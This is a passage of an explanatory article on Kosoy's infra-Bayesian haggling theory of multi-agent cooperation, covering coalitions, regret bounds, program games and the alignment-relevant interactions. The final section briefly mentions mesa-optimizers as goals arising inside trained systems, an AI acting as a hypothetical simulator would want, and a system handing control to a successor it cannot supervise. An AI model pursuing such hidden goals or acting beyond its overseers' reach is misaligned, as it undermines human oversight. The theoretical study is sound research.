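By the time the players' demands become compatible, they may have refuted many of the hypotheses they now need. An agent that defected several times, then cooperated while the other player defected, may have accidentally entered some passwords and seen them fail. Kosoy suggests including looser versions of each password hypothesis that allow small departures from the final pattern without changing its value, and hopes that enough of them would survive.

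Players with an uneven agreement also have to agree on its timing. If player one expects to be exploited in the fourth round of each four-round cycle, but player two plans to defect in the third, both hypotheses fail, even though the players agree about the payoffs. Steady mutual cooperation avoids this problem because every round is the same.

A larger restriction is that the hypotheses contain no probabilities. If an opponent plays tit-for-tat but makes a random mistake one time in a hundred, the mistakes will eventually refute every hypothesis worth more than 1. The agent then assumes that anything can happen, so it defects forever and gets little more than 1, when cooperating would have brought it nearly 2. The plans are also deterministic, so an opponent in rock-paper-scissors might predict each move. The hypothesis that allows everything is therefore worth only what a player gets by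 losing every round, which is less than the maximin payoff that infra-Bayesian agents can secure by randomising.

If the hypotheses included probabilities, a single surprising move would no longer refute one, and the agent would need a statistical test. Kosoy has said that the version without probabilities looks fairly straightforward to prove, while the one with them "might be quite hairy". *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, an April 2025 announcement of a paper by Appel and Kosoy, has since described general bounds on how much an infra-Bayesian learner with such hypotheses can lose while learning. Those bounds apply to one learner's losses and don't establish what two learners will converge to.

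According to the write-up, the biggest obstacle to a natural theory is the reliance on one type of algorithm. Everything above depends on step 2, in which agents try the most favourable hypotheses first. The scholar and Kosoy believe a more general condition could replace this step, but they have not identified one.

### How firmly Kosoy has stated the result

Kosoy first stated the result in a forum comment that still described haggling as a working name. She wrote confidently that infra-Bayesian agents now "converge to Pareto efficient outcomes", but added qualifications in footnotes. She had not written out a full proof, and the result held only in some limit. It also needed reasonable assumptions about the prior, and assumptions about the algorithm that she considered plausible but did not yet fully understand. The 2024 write-up was more cautious. It gave an informal sketch in a toy model,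 in which two-player games typically, but not always, end efficiently.

That December, Kosoy was still looking for a general justification of superrationality. She reviewed Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023), which proposes that distant agents could cooperate by proving things about each other. She was unconvinced, partly because searching for proofs takes too much computation, but she expected a mathematical justification to exist "along other lines".

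Her later review of the haggling write-up, for LessWrong's annual review of older posts, is the most guarded. She calls the argument pretty informal and says "there is not even a rigorous conjecture at present". This is a fair description, even though the write-up labels two statements as conjectures. The first requires password lengths to vary "enough" without specifying how much, and the second doesn't specify which priors it applies to. Kosoy also discloses that she is hardly an impartial reviewer, since the post was based on her own work.

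Even a proof would not remove her other reservation, that the agents do not seem to learn a theory of mind. In her words, they are "just sort of trial-and-erroring until something sticks". For example, Alice and Bob each end up with a false belief about why the other started cooperating.

### Other learners that come to cooperate

In her review, Kosoy notes a resemblance to aspiration-based learning, citing 2013 work by Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich. In simple algorithms of this type, an agent has an aspiration level, a payoff it considers good enough. It repeats a move that meets this level and otherwise tries something else, while the level gradually moves toward the payoffs it is getting.

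Suppose two such agents start the Prisoner's Dilemma with high aspirations, and both aspirations have since fallen to between 1 and 2. Mutual defection gives each agent 1, which satisfies neither. If one exploits the other, the victim gets 0 and soon changes its move. Only mutual cooperation satisfies both, so they keep cooperating if they both cooperate before their aspirations fall further. Haggling works similarly, with demands in place of aspirations. But its agents also have hypotheses about how the opponent responds, and Proposition 1 protects them when one of those hypotheses is true.

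Recent experiments also suggest that learners can arrive at cooperation by first trying to exploit each other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with each payoff one point lower than here. Each network played half its games against another learning network. In the other half, it faced a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A network could find out which kind of opponent it had only from the opponent's moves.

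Networks trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under both training methods the researchers tried. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the networks at the start what kind of opponent they faced, the networks ended up defecting against each other.

To find out why, the researchers took a network that had trained only against fixed strategies and had learned to adapt to its opponent during a game. They froze its weights and trained a second network against it. The second network learned to extort the first, exploiting its adaptation to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When the researchers then trained two extorting networks against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, first within single games and then as a lasting change in how they played. With one of the two training methods, the cooperation was unstable, and some pairs later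 returned to mutual defection.

As in haggling, two players who both want more than a fair share end up cooperating because neither can get it. But these networks do learn to tell what sort of opponent they are facing, which is closer to the theory of mind that Kosoy finds missing from her own agents. They learn this over a very large number of training games against varied opponents, whereas haggling agents are supposed to reach an agreement within a single long game, starting with only their priors.

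## Games with three or more players, and what the theory would mean for alignment

When two players haggle, they can settle on a good deal only if both accept it. With three or more players, some of them may find a deal that gives them high payoffs whatever the others do, so they have no reason to keep haggling. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* calls such a group a coalition and gives two small games in which coalitions cause problems.

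### Two games with three players

In the cake-splitting game, each of three players names one of the others. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 of the cake each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, all three get 1/3. A match therefore wastes 1/6 of the cake, but each matched player gets 1/12 more than they would without a match.

Haggling agents try their most favourable hypotheses first, so all three begin by demanding 5/12 and looking for a partner. Eventually two of them name each other and each sees what it expected. Nothing the third player does can change that, so the pair stays together forever. If each player is equally likely to end up in the pair, each gets an average payoff of 2/3 × 5/12, or 5/18. This is less than the 1/3 each could expect if nobody looked for a partner. Yet the outcome is Pareto-efficient, because the two partners already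 have the highest payoff they can get in the game.

In the second game, the outcome itself is inefficient. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3, with these results:

| Requests (Alice, Bob, Charlie) | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 2, 2, anything | 2, 2, 0 |
| Anything else | 0, 0, 0 |

All three start by demanding 3. Alice and Bob can get it only if Charlie asks for 1, and Charlie can get it only if Alice and Bob both ask for 1, so everyone's hypotheses fail. If their demands fall at about the same rate, Alice and Bob will soon settle for 2. They can get 2 whatever Charlie does, so they keep asking for it forever and Charlie gets 0. All three would have done better if Alice and Bob had each got 3 and Charlie had got 1.

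Charlie loses by holding out. If Charlie's demand had fallen to 1 while Alice and Bob still wanted 3, all three demands would have been compatible. In a two-player game, the player who concedes more slowly usually gets the better deal, but here Alice and Bob have an alternative that doesn't involve Charlie. Even when all three demand 2, they could all get it by alternating between payoffs of 3, 3, 1 and 1, 1, 3, but that would require all three to coordinate, while the alternative requires only Alice and Bob to do so.

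### When a coalition can lock in its demands

A coalition can secure its demands if its members have a joint plan that gives each of them, on average, what they demand, whatever the other players do. This depends on whether outsiders can predict the coalition's moves. Suppose a coalition earns 1 in each round unless an outsider guesses which of two moves it is about to make. It can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin in secret to choose its move. Haggling agents, however, follow fixed repeating patterns, which an outsider could learn and then guess correctly every time, so the coalition can't guarantee anything. The write-up therefore uses a stricter test for these agents, in which outsiders can choose their moves based on the coalition's. Kosoy suggests that more sophisticated learners might get around this with cryptography.

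Once a coalition locks in, the other players can keep only those hypotheses that fit what it is doing. They go on haggling until some of them can lock in too, treating the first coalition's pattern as fixed. The process ends when every player belongs to a coalition, which may have just one member. Kosoy's name for this kind of outcome is a haggling equilibrium. In *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, each coalition has to meet two conditions:

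- Its members can guarantee their payoffs, given the patterns that earlier coalitions have locked in.
- No rival group could have guaranteed more to every one of its own members, because that group would then have formed instead.

The second condition makes sense only if the rival group comes from within the coalition. If all the players together counted as a rival group, the condition would exclude 2, 2, 0 in the game above, since everyone prefers 3, 3, 1. It would also exclude mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But haggling can end in either of these outcomes.

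With this reading, the definition covers both ways the Prisoner's Dilemma can end. When the players cooperate, they form a coalition of two. When they defect, one player has locked in alone at the maximin payoff of 1, and the other can do no better than to defect too.

Kosoy leaves open whether every game has at least one Pareto-efficient haggling equilibrium. Every two-player game does. Any efficient payoffs that give each player at least the maximin payoff are an equilibrium, because neither player can guarantee more alone and no plan gives both of them more. With three players, two of them may be able to guarantee themselves more by ignoring the third, and their deal may be inefficient for the group. Even if every game has an efficient equilibrium, the players may not find it. Alice, Bob and Charlie have one with payoffs of 3, 3 and 1, but they miss it if they concede at similar rates.

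Locking in also requires the same players to keep meeting, so it can't work in a population game, even if agents can see an opponent's entire internal state. As future work, Kosoy tentatively suggests giving such agents a series of hypotheses in which increasingly large shares of the population are cooperative.

### Two ways to complete the theory

Kosoy reviewed the May 2024 write-up, apparently in the winter of 2025–26, since LessWrong's users review each year's posts about a year later. In the review she describes two ways the theory might be completed. One is to require that a good agent converge to a haggling equilibrium, then find algorithms that meet this requirement without needing too much data or computation. The other is to show that this convergence follows from requirements that make sense for a single agent, such as robust regret bounds, perhaps with some additions.

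It would be more reassuring if systems reached haggling equilibria just by learning well enough, because developers would then build such systems even if they had given no thought to other agents. If the systems also had to meet an extra requirement, developers would have to know about it and choose to adopt it.

Regret is the amount an agent loses compared with some benchmark. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, studied an agent that chooses an action in each round, observes the result and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions over results. The environment fits M if it always stays within these sets, though it may change over time and react to what the agent has done. Let V(M) be the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under M. Then, for the worst environment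 that fits M,

regret after T rounds = T × V(M) − expected total reward

In Appel and Kosoy's sense, an agent can learn a class of hypotheses if its regret on every hypothesis in the class grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1, where T is the number of rounds. If regret equals √T, the average regret per round is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Researchers often measure regret against the best action in hindsight instead, but earlier work had found environments of this kind in which that regret must be exponentially large in the length of an episode.

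Appel and Kosoy's main tool is a quantity they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward per round an agent may have to give up because it can't yet tell the relevant hypotheses apart, where ε is the size of the differences it can't detect. If this quantity shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent has a good enough method of prediction, the agent can learn the class of hypotheses. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can.

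Their algorithm makes predictions using an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the market predicts too much reward. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely, which limits both kinds of error. The agent then chooses actions that balance earning rewards against learning which hypotheses are true. In *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, Kosoy notes that the market resembles Garrabrant induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. She takes this connection as a sign that the research is on the right path.

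In one case that Appel and Kosoy consider, a gap remains between the upper bound on regret, which grows like T^(5/6), and the lower bound, which grows like T^(3/4). For a robust form of reinforcement learning, in which each hypothesis only partly specifies what follows an action, they improved the best known rate from T^(2/3) to about √T, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

These results show that an agent can meet robust regret bounds in a wide range of settings, which is the starting point of the second route. They don't show that agents who meet those bounds will reach a haggling equilibrium. As with the guarantee for a single haggling agent, two learners could both meet the bounds while defecting against each other forever.

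Kosoy has since presented other work on single learners. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory includes her talk *Ambiguous Online Learning*, about a learner that may give several answers at once.

### Five possible worlds

Kosoy is unsure what even the outline of a theory of many agents will look like. In a forum comment that she calls recent in her review, so probably from 2025, she described five possibilities, modelled on the five worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo proposed for complexity theory.

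| World | What kind of theory exists | Cooperation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nihiland** | None, even for a single agent | No general principles apply | The problem may not be well defined |
| **Discordia** | One for single agents only | Conflict is probably common, even among very sophisticated agents | There is no principled way to serve several users, and perhaps none to handle uncertainty about values |
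| **Linguistica** | One that divides agents into types | Strong guarantees hold only within a type | An AI system must be given, or must learn, the human type |
| **Economica** | One for all agents, with requirements that only make sense when there are several | Strong cooperation may be very common | Ignoring these requirements could forfeit large gains from trade |
| **Harmonia** | One for all agents, which follows from requirements on a single agent | Sufficiently rational agents get strong guarantees automatically | The theory still helps with uncertain values and several users |

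Kosoy considers Nihiland and Discordia quite unlikely and finds Economica, Harmonia and Linguistica plausible. Economica would correspond to making haggling equilibrium a separate requirement, and Harmonia to deriving it from single-agent requirements. Her example of how Linguistica might come about is reflective oracles, because agents would have guarantees only with others that used the same oracle.

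The border between Linguistica and Economica depends on what happens when agents differ slightly. Kosoy would call the world Economica if the agents' guarantees weakened gradually as their differences grew, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal about subjective fairness as a model. Suppose Alice thinks an equal split of 100 is fair, but Bob offers her 40 and keeps 60. Under the proposal, Alice accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so Bob can expect slightly less than 50 and gains nothing by offering less than she thinks fair. If their ideas of fairness differ only a little, Alice rarely refuses, so they lose little.

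If the haggling argument holds up, it would be evidence against Linguistica, since the players can have different hypotheses and different priors. But they must all give enough weight to password hypotheses, and an agent without any might never find a way to cooperate. If rational agents automatically reached a haggling equilibrium, Harmonia would also be less pleasant than its name suggests, because Charlie gets 0 in such an equilibrium.

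Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who cannot influence each other but can reason about each other. In the comment, Kosoy leaves aside how much of it the correct theory would imply. She believes the theory would probably imply some, except in Nihiland and Discordia, but she considers the opposite view tenable.

### When players can renegotiate and still do badly

Research on programs that read each other's code gives a more pessimistic result. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, no meeting takes place and both principals get 0. This can happen if each principal wrongly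 expects the other's program to give way, and so submits a program that insists on that principal's favourite slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues let the programs renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen by default and, if the result is inefficient, announces a set of better outcomes that it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. The researchers use the term "Pareto meet minimum" for the pair of payoffs made up of each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the meeting game, it is 1 each. They prove that, under certain assumptions, being willing to renegotiate at least that far never lowers a player's expected payoff. The main assumption is that players are confident that others won't punish them for this willingness. If players also accept more outcomes whenever doing so doesn't lower their expected payoff, they are sure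 of at least these payoffs.

However, they may get hardly any more, even after many rounds of renegotiation that each benefit both sides. This can happen if each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, and so concedes as little as possible. If each of ten rounds adds 0.01, both finish with 1.1, although tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give them an average of 2. The bound is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the outcome in which one player is exploited is efficient and gives that player 0, which is less than they can guarantee by defecting.

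The proof shows that some beliefs lead to this result, but not that such beliefs are likely. The players submit their programs only once, so they can't find out that they were too optimistic, whereas a haggling agent would see its hypothesis fail and lower its demand. Kosoy hopes to extend haggling to single encounters through logical time. That would help here only if the agents corrected their optimism in imagined encounters before the real one.

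### The interactions that matter for alignment

In her review, Kosoy lists seven kinds of interaction that a theory of alignment may need to cover. The examples here are only illustrations.

- An AI system and its user, which Kosoy places at the very core of the problem. A user who finds an assistant too cautious may start exaggerating requests, while the assistant learns to discount them. Each is trying to learn about someone who is also learning.
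- The user and other agents. An assistant that sells a user's car must represent the user in the bargaining. If it studies the user's past sales to learn their preferences, it also has to judge whether a low price was a gift to a friend or the result of weak bargaining.
- Possible versions of the user. Suppose an AI system can't tell whether its user cares more about income or free time. It could treat the two possibilities as two people with different wishes and look for a plan that both would accept.
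- Several users. Two people who share an assistant may want it to spend the same money on different things.
- An AI system and hypothetical agents. An AI system might consider the hypothesis that some distant being is simulating it and controls what it observes. If it took this seriously, it might act as that being would want. Kosoy says that mesa-optimizers, which are processes with goals of their own that arise inside a trained system, can sometimes be regarded as attacks of this kind.
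- An AI system and its successor. A system that designs its own replacement may have to hand over control to an agent whose later decisions it can't supervise.
- Several AI systems. Systems built by competing companies might bid against each other for the same electricity every day. This matters most if no single system becomes dominant.

Some of these interactions can easily involve more than two parties, so the coalition problem matters for them too. Suppose an AI system had three hypotheses about what its user wants and chose a plan by having the three possible users bargain. Two users with similar wishes could impose a plan that gave the third nothing, and the third might be the real user.
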